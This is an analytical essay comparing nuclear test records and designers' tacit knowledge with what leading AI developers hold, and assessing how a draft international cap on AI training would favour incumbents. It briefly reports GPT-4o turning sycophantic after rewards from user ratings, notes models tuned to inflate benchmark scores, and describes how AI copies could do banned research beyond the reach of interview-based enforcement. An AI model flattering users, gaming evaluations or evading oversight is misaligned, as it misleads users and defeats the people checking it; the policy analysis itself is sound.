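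The dates in the table also do not show how long weapon design took on its own, because every state had to produce its nuclear material too. Livermore is a clearer test of design experience. When it opened in 1952, its staff could use American material and had a right to see Los Alamos's documents, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its first two devices failed in 1953, the first so badly that it left its test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried unusual designs instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures may reflect the designs as much as the inexperience.

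Pakistan is closer to an example of a state using stolen or borrowed test data. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a Chinese test. By their account, Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

### Knowing which parts of a code to trust

The other main evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American laboratories, including designers and the computer specialists who supported them. One interviewee said the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

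Much of that training goes into learning where a code fails. A designer who has seen a code overstate the yield of one family of devices knows to distrust it for that family, even if no one wrote the warning down. A thief would get the code without that experience. In the invented example, the stolen code would give 80 for B1, and only someone who had worked on the second family would suspect that the answer was too high.

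Manufacturing weapons also takes judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore reviewed 150 to 200 reports a month, for each weapon system, of parts nicked or scratched in production, and decided which defects mattered. Test results do not contain those decisions for a factory in another country with different machines.

The designers had a reason to stress their own importance, because many opposed a test ban and a code that anyone could use would have weakened their case for continued testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes.

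They also conceded that computers and commercial equipment now do some of what early designers had to learn to do by hand, and that a state that knows a weapon is possible can concentrate on one approach, which the first designers could not. They thought tacit knowledge probably matters less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, because three of the four later states took that step in less time than the United States did.

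Dennis, reviewing the argument for intelligence analysts, concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge causes more early failures and makes a weapons programme longer and more expensive, but is unlikely to stop it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how states acquire this knowledge. They educate their own scientists, send some to foreign laboratories, often under a civilian programme, and bring them home to train others. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. States almost never recruit foreign weapon designers.

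This route works for many skills, including reactor physics, metallurgy and computing, but it doesn't provide experience of comparing a prediction with a nuclear explosion. Before 1996 a newcomer could get that experience by testing, as all five states in the table did. A state that stole American codes today and wanted to keep to the test ban would have to learn the codes' weaknesses from whatever test results came with them.

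### Can the knowledge survive without tests?

If designers learned their judgement from nuclear tests, a test ban should also erode the expertise of states with long test records. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that tacit knowledge might vanish if design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, and that states that wanted nuclear weapons again would then have to reinvent them. They warned that a test ban alone could cause some of this loss. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

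Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has questioned the view of tacit knowledge behind this prediction. He treats such knowledge less as a fixed stock that one generation hands to the next and more as something people produce by working together. On his view, designers who lose one way of working can develop another, and may write down things that nobody needed to explain when tests could settle arguments.

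When testing ended, weapon scientists lost the event that had proved their competence to colleagues and the government. Sims and Christopher Henke, in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), describe the response as a repair, in which the laboratories preserved the old expertise but also rebuilt its credibility through new kinds of work and new relations between the institutions involved. The annual assessment, the ratio of margin to uncertainty and the campaign to remove knobs from the codes all fit that description.

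The laboratories' history since 1992 partly supports Sims and Henke. American designers have found and fixed problems in warheads, improved the codes, and trained successors who never saw a test. But the designers' credibility is easier to observe than their competence, because no test explosion can now prove a trusted designer wrong.

Rebuilding expertise in this way also requires old results to practise on. A young American designer can calculate a test from 1975, compare the answer with the measurements, and ask someone older why they differ. The United States has more than a thousand tests on file, which gives the designer hundreds of unfamiliar cases to try. A Chinese designer has at most 45 tests, and an Indian designer has six devices, one of them in dispute.

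## What do leading AI developers hold that resembles test data?

Leading AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the Claude and GPT models, have a head start that consists of their models, records of how they trained them, data from users and suppliers, evaluation scores, and their staff's know-how. They have no single archive like the American nuclear test record.

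The behaviour of a large AI model depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, which computers adjust in small steps during a training run. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing working code, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and leaves the developer with a file of weights.

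A nuclear test record has four properties that together make it a lasting advantage. A state that keeps to the test ban cannot replace it, and its owner can keep it secret. It stays valid, because plutonium behaves as it did in 1975. Designers need it for their next step, because only old tests can check a calculation of a whole weapon. AI developers' holdings share these properties to different degrees.

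### Model weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, sell access to it, and adapt it to new work with far less computation than training it took. Weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits a second. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

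Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, where customers can send requests and read the answers. Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

A strong model can also help build its successor by writing training examples, inventing exercises, checking answers and programming experiments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was doing this with an unreleased model called Model 2. Staff used it and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, generating data and long tasks that a model carries out alone. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

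Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Three months later, the gap between internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also said the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

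The article's sources were anonymous, and it gives no scores to show how large the gap is. But it lists two results that support their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the weights become more like a secret archive, because rivals cannot use the models or study their answers. Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The reply is about safety and does not dispute the competitive advantage.

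### How quickly others catch up

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models roughly measures how long a lead in weights lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index of ability that combines many evaluations. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

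Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, the closest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

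These estimates agree fairly well with one made for a different purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. By contrast, the gap between China's 45 nuclear tests and the American total has lasted thirty years.

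All of these measurements probably understate the leaders' advantage. Outsiders can score only the models they have access to, so the measured lag leaves out unreleased ones. If the best internal model is three months ahead of anything public, a measured lag of 93 days is really about six months. Developers can also tune a model to well-known evaluations, which makes a follower look closer than it is in ordinary use.

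The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the leaders gain 2 index points a month, a follower four months behind trails by 8 points. If the leaders speed up to 4 points a month and the follower stays four months behind, the gap doubles to 16 points.

Even so, developers behind the leaders now make models that can compete with theirs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other long tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A developer's older weights still work as well as they did when training ended, but it cannot charge as much for them once a rival gives away a similar model.

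### Distillation

A rival can learn from a closed model without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch, because the second model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the benefit of training on another model's solutions when it published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained one copy of an open-weight model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which the copy found its own solutions, and trained another copy on solutions written by R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy answered about 47 per cent correctly and the second about 73 per cent. A rival working from outside would probably gain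 less, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had full access to its reasoning.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had found three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, including about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic had an interest in making the accusation because it was campaigning for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Its figures count the companies' exchanges with Claude but don't measure how much their models improved.

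The effect of distillation on the measured lag is therefore unknown. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the closest followers, but the company also has its own researchers and training runs, and access to a large body of published work. In 1999, American intelligence agencies similarly could not determine how much of China's progress in warheads came from espionage.

Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding part of the output. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way. Hiding the reasoning slowed rivals less than OpenAI might have hoped, perhaps because o1's release had already shown that the approach worked.

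### User interactions, purchased data and training tasks

A company with many users sees what people ask for, where the model fails, and which of two answers they prefer. It can train on these records if its terms allow. Any company with a popular product can collect similar records. A newcomer can pay people to write conversations, but it can't easily buy records of what hundreds of millions of people want in ordinary use.

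User ratings can also mislead, because what people like is often different from what is correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The model began to flatter people and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the new signal had weakened another one that had kept this behaviour in check.

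Developers buy much of the rest from specialist suppliers, who sell to several of them at once. This limits how exclusive the data can be. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for most of the leading companies. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Meta, a competitor, could have learned from Google's orders what Google was working on.

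Training tasks have become more important as reinforcement learning has grown. A typical task is a broken program with automatic checks that pass only when the model has repaired it. A task remains useful while the model succeeds at it only some of the time. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the amount it can learn from a pass-or-fail result is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, so it then learns about 25 times less from the same task. Developers must therefore keep replacing their tasks as their models improve, and their old tasks are most useful to trailing developers whose models still fail at them.

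### Evaluation results

Of everything AI developers hold, evaluations look the most like nuclear tests. Each one measures a complete system, and a score, like a yield, is an integral measurement, which combines the effects of many processes into one number. A model may answer 80 per cent of mathematics questions correctly because it can do the mathematics or because similar questions appeared in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show which.

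But a developer can repeat an evaluation, because answering questions leaves a model unchanged, whereas an explosive test destroys the device. As long as the developer keeps the weights, it can replace lost results or put new questions to an old model. Weapon designers cannot add measurements to a past test.

Evaluation results also go out of date faster. On the furniture questions, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". A benchmark can't separate two models if it is too easy or too hard for both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

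Leading AI developers keep the evaluations that matter most to them private. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. The evidence included Anthropic's own sets of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. Such results let a developer tell earlier than outsiders which of its methods are working.

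### Staff and their know-how

Engineers who have worked on large training runs know which warning signs matter, which published methods fail in practice and which small choices make a difference. Some of this is tacit knowledge, like that of weapon designers, and engineers take it with them when they change employers. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He and several colleagues from the GPT-3 work left and in 2021 founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

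Staff often move between AI developers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 67 per cent of OpenAI's were still there two years after joining. It also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That year Meta recruited researchers from its rivals, and one of them, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT, became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so companies there rely mainly on pay to keep people and on trade secret law to protect information.

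Trade secret law punishes copying files more easily than using experience, and researchers who take only what they remember to a new job have usually broken no law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while planning his own company in China. Like Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos, he was able to copy a great deal before anyone noticed.

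*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, reports the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security like that of wartime Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. The Soviet case only partly supports him. A leaked idea can show a rival which approach to try, but the rival still has to make it work, just as Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

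Know-how probably keeps its value longer than data from a particular model, but parts of it go out of date when methods change. Someone who left a leading company before reinforcement learning became central would have missed much of what its engineers have since learned.

### Records of large training runs

Large training runs are too expensive for much trial and error, so developers try out ideas in small ones and predict how well those ideas will work at a larger scale. The record of a large run shows whether the prediction held.

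Suppose a company does three small training runs and measures each model's error rate. The error falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation, so the company predicts errors for two much larger runs.

| Computation used | Predicted error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 50 |
| 10 | | 40 |
| 100 | | 32 |
| 1,000 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.5 | 23 |

The run at 1,000 units matches the prediction, but the one at 10,000 units gives 23 instead of 20.5. The company now knows that predictions from its small runs are about 12 per cent too optimistic at this scale. A newcomer with the same three small runs would also predict 20.5, and could not find the error without paying for the large run. Weapon designers learned their scaling factors in the same way.

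A record also lets the company see when the error began to fall more slowly than expected, what engineers changed and which machines failed. Meta published some of this information for its Llama 3 model in 2024. In a 54-day stretch of training on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. A newcomer that has trained models only on a few hundred chips will rarely have met these problems.

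In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used runs with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation to accurately predict the model's final error on text. It also predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. Some abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done steadily worse than smaller ones, so without the large run OpenAI would have expected GPT-4 to do poorly. Instead, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

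The rules that companies use for such predictions can be wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-weight Gopher with about the same amount of training computation. DeepMind published the result, so other developers could apply it without training 400 models themselves.

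The same is true of many failed experiments. If a company tries twenty ideas and one works, its records of the other nineteen could save a rival from repeating them. But a rival who learns which idea worked has little need for those records. When DeepSeek estimated in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, it said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Anyone who used the published recipe got much of the benefit of that work without paying for it.

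How long a record stays useful depends on how much the method changes. A record from 2022 may describe a data mixture, model structure and chip type that nobody uses any more. General patterns, such as how error falls with computation, last longer than the particular numbers. As with calibrated weapons codes, the danger is applying an old correction outside the range where it was measured.

### What Anthropic withheld from METR's assessment

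The best recent evidence that developers value their research records comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR unusual access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

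METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its public estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

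Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including internal models raised the estimate of acceleration to 1.9, from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7. An outsider working only from public models would therefore have seen a weaker acceleration, although both figures lie within METR's margin of error.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had seen measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computation in each area, internal models' scores, and forecasts for a future model.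 These kinds of records most resemble test data, but outsiders do not know exactly which of them Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz notes that the withheld material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and complaining that AI companies seemed to put competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026).

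Anthropic was willing to bear that criticism, which suggests it thinks the information would help its rivals. Governments' efforts to finish their last nuclear tests before the ban similarly suggest that they valued test data. But a company can also have other reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily check a claim that information is commercially sensitive. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival who obtained it would still have had to work out what it meant.

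An earlier case shows how selective publication can affect what outsiders believe. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI in its research at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

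### The four properties compared

| Holding | Can others replace it? | Can the holder keep it exclusive? | How long does it stay valid? | Does the next step need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test record | Only by testing again | Yes, if well guarded | For decades | Yes, to check a whole weapon |
| Model weights | Yes, often with a similar model within months | The file, yes, but some abilities leak through answers | The model keeps working, but its lead lasts months | Increasingly, as a source of data and code |
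| Records of large runs | Yes, by repeating the runs | Partly, since staff move and companies publish | Until methods change | Yes, to predict larger runs |
| User data, purchased data and tasks | Mostly, with money or many users | User data more than purchased data | Until models outgrow it | Some of it |
| Evaluation results | Yes, while the weights exist | Private ones | Often under a year | Yes, but developers can produce new ones |
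| Staff know-how | Yes, by hiring | No | Probably a few years | Yes |

Records of large training runs are the closest thing AI developers have to nuclear test data. Both contain measurements of a complete system at a scale that smaller experiments cannot reach, and people use both to correct predictions about the next system. The main difference is that a rival with enough money can repeat a training run, whereas a state that wants more test data has to break the test ban. A limit on training could remove that difference for runs above the permitted size.

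Records of runs would still be a less durable advantage than nuclear test data. Plutonium fissions the same way it did in 1975, so a test from that year remains evidence about the same physics. AI developers change their data and methods from year to year, as though weapon designers kept moving from one family of designs to another. A developer that stopped making large runs would gradually lose confidence in its old corrections, although it would still know more than a competitor that had never made large runs.

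Model weights differ most from test data, because they are the product itself. Someone who stole a weapons code and test data would still need designers, a factory and nuclear material to make a warhead, whereas someone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run the model at full strength the same day. A strong model can also help design the next experiment and produce new measurements, which a test record can't do. A developer can use the weights to generate new training tasks and run new evaluations, replacing much of what it might lose from its other holdings.

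A thief could do the same, but the weights alone would not show how the developer had trained the model. To build a better one, the thief would need to find out which data and methods had worked, and could use the stolen model to help.

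## Would limits on AI training protect the developers already ahead?

Existing laws do not forbid large training runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every current rule with a computation threshold places duties on developers who train models above it, and none places duties on running a finished model (inference). A developer that meets these duties may train as large a model as it can afford and run it as often as it likes.

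Stricter proposals would limit the training itself. How far they would protect a leader against a newcomer depends on what exactly they forbid.

| Kind of limit | What a leader could still do | What a newcomer could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on computation in new runs, well below past runs | Use, sell and refine its existing models | Train a model on the scale the leader used |
| A ban on further training of existing models | Run them unchanged, with better prompts and tools | Adapt an open-weight model to its own needs |
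| A pause on runs larger than any so far | Use and refine its models, and train others of the same size | Overtake the leader with a larger run |
| A limit that exempts models already built | Keep using a model that nobody else may now make | Make or use a new model of the same kind |
| A limit that covers models already built | Whatever the rule allows everyone | Whatever the rule forbids everyone |

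Whether a cap on training protects the leader depends heavily on its level. Suppose a leader has trained a model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which is not far beyond current practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶ operations in February, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts their growth at fivefold a year, which turns 10²⁶ into 10²⁷ in about 17 months. If governments forbid only runs above 10²⁷, the leader cannot build a bigger model, but a newcomer with enough money can match the existing one. If they cap every new run at 10²⁴, the newcomer can use only a thousandth of the computation that the leader used.

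A ban on further training of existing models would hurt both the leading developer and newcomers. The leader could no longer train its model to correct weaknesses or update its knowledge. But it could let the model use more computation on each answer, which the safety report lists among the ways to improve a model after training. A newcomer without its own model would have to use open-weight models as they are or train one from scratch.

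### The draft agreement

The most detailed public proposal for a cap is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until developers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might have to last for decades.

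Article IV sets different limits for new models and for models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Article II makes the distinction by counting any further training of an existing model as "post-training", whatever its purpose.

| Operations in the run | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
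| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing, on site, before a run that needs approval could begin. They would see the training code and data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small company could not easily break the cap in secret.

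Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The draft covers further training of these models but would not require anyone to delete them or stop using them. Companies could go on running existing services such as ChatGPT. Developers have published the weights of many of the models, so governments could not stop people from using those, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop large modifications.

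The limit on further training would be severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which was built on V3. These figures are rough, but the difference suggests that turning V3 into R1 took several times the 10²³ operations the draft would allow. However, the limit applies to each run, and Scher and colleagues do not specify whether several runs on one model would count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs if they recognised that the runs were connected.

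Article VIII also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues consider restrictions on research undesirable but necessary, because better methods let a developer do more with the same computation. If methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models.

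A cap on AI training has been compared with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and arguably hindered the development of larger warheads at least somewhat. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty fitted the ban to what they could verify, leaving underground tests legal because other states could not easily detect them. Both treaties limited new tests and let states keep the weapons and data they already had.

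Scher and colleagues also cite two agreements that took more from the leaders, to show that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Unlike navies over the treaty limit, which lost ships, a developer that had already trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would keep it.

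### How long would a newcomer need?

A newcomer limited to 10²⁴ operations can match a model that took 10²⁷ only when better methods and data have made training a thousand times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, this takes

ln 1,000 / ln *g* years.

At a threefold improvement a year, the wait is 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years. Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models made between 2012 and 2023.

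Newer estimates disagree widely. In the latest, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in October and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year. His main estimate is for the cost of running a model, because he wanted to know how much research AI systems could do with a fixed number of chips. The newcomer needs cheaper training, so his figure fits this example only roughly.

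Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that the computation needed for training falls tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His guess includes the later stages of training, which the older study left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation a newcomer needs to match an ability someone else has already achieved fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and expects a fall of about 20-fold the following year.

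| Estimate | Improvement a year | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Years at the ends of the estimate's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 6.3 | |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 7.5 | 3.4 to 16 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.0 | 1.8 to 10 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2.3 | 1.3 to 10 |

The fastest estimates may be too high, because they rely on benchmark scores, which developers can inflate by tuning their models. But even at the slow end of the ranges, the newcomer would catch up with a fixed target within 10 to 16 years. States have no comparable way to get new results from nuclear explosions.

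The newcomer's small scale might also slow it down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important improvements, such as the switch to the transformer design used in modern language models, save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better methods may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. A newcomer at 10²⁴ operations might therefore gain less from a new method than a leader would at 10²⁷. This is uncertain because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the draft's cap.

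Distilling the leader's model would shorten the wait. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original language model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. With a similar reduction, the newcomer would need efficiency to improve 30-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which would take 3.1 years at the threefold rate or 3.7 at Tadepalli's. These figures may be too low, because some of the measured efficiency gains probably already come from distillation. The newcomer would also need access to the leader's model, and under the draft agreement inspectors could refuse to approve training on another model's output.

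Open weights could remove most of the wait, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A newcomer that downloaded one on the day the cap took effect would have a model nearly as good as the leader's public one, without doing a large training run. It could also refine the model as much as the leader could refine its own, since the limit of 10²³ operations would apply to both. A cluster of 100 H100s could do the largest permitted refinement in about 12 days. The newcomer would still trail the leader's unreleased models, and developers might stop publishing weights if they expected a cap.

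Officials enforcing a cap would also have good reason to stop newcomers from catching up. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends updating any computation threshold so that it still catches dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If officials cut the cap to a third of its level each year to match a threefold gain in efficiency, the newcomer would make no progress. The draft's research limits would have a similar effect. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, the newcomer's wait would grow from 6.3 years to 38.

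Supporters of a low cap therefore cannot fairly promise newcomers that they will catch up. If the leader's model is safe, a newcomer who matches it does no harm, and officials could leave the cap where it is. But officials would have to know that the abilities a model gains from 10²⁷ training operations are safe. Nobody knows this, which is partly why Scher and colleagues propose a cap far below that level.

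### What the leaders would keep

Leading developers would keep their best models and could still improve how they use them. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of training because it leaves a model's weights unchanged. They recognise that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on important tests, and Article XIII would let officials check for this.

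The leaders' models can also do research, and METR thinks AI explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a similar sign at OpenAI, where contributors to the code of Codex, its programming agent, completed very demanding tasks on about 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

A cap on training runs could preserve the leader's advantage if research were not limited too. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations, and the leader's models help it improve its training methods twice as fast as the newcomer can, with the results kept secret. The newcomer would need 6.3 years to match the old 10²⁷ model within the cap. The leader would need only 3.1 years, and could then build better models. By then, the newcomer's methods would be about 32 times more efficient than at the start, and would need to improve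 another 32-fold to match the old model.

Tadepalli's analysis suggests why a cap on training might not stop AI progress from accelerating. In his model of AI research, the computation that matters is inference, which determines how many copies of an AI model can work on research at once, and a cap on training would not limit it. In 49 per cent of his simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with no additional chips or staff, though he warns against reading this as a probability. His model also leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, which a cap would create, so it does not show that a leading developer under a cap would accelerate in this way.

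Scher and colleagues anticipated part of the problem, writing that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability. METR's assessment makes that judgement much harder to defend now, at least for the strongest models. This weakens the draft, because they also think inspectors can detect the training of a new model far more easily than they can tell whether an existing one is doing forbidden research.

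Article VIII would make such research illegal for everyone, but officials would enforce it mainly by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. These methods work best when people do the research. A leading developer could instead assign it to copies of its model, running in a data centre that the agreement allows it to operate. A newcomer with weaker models would have to hire people, who could report violations.

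### What the leaders would lose

The gap between leaders and newcomers is growing, and a cap would stop part of that growth. If leaders now use 1,000 times as much computation as a newcomer that stays at 10²⁴ operations, and they continue to increase it fivefold a year, the gap will be 5,000-fold after one year and 25,000-fold after two. With a cap, the gap in computation would stay at 1,000-fold while the newcomer's methods improved.

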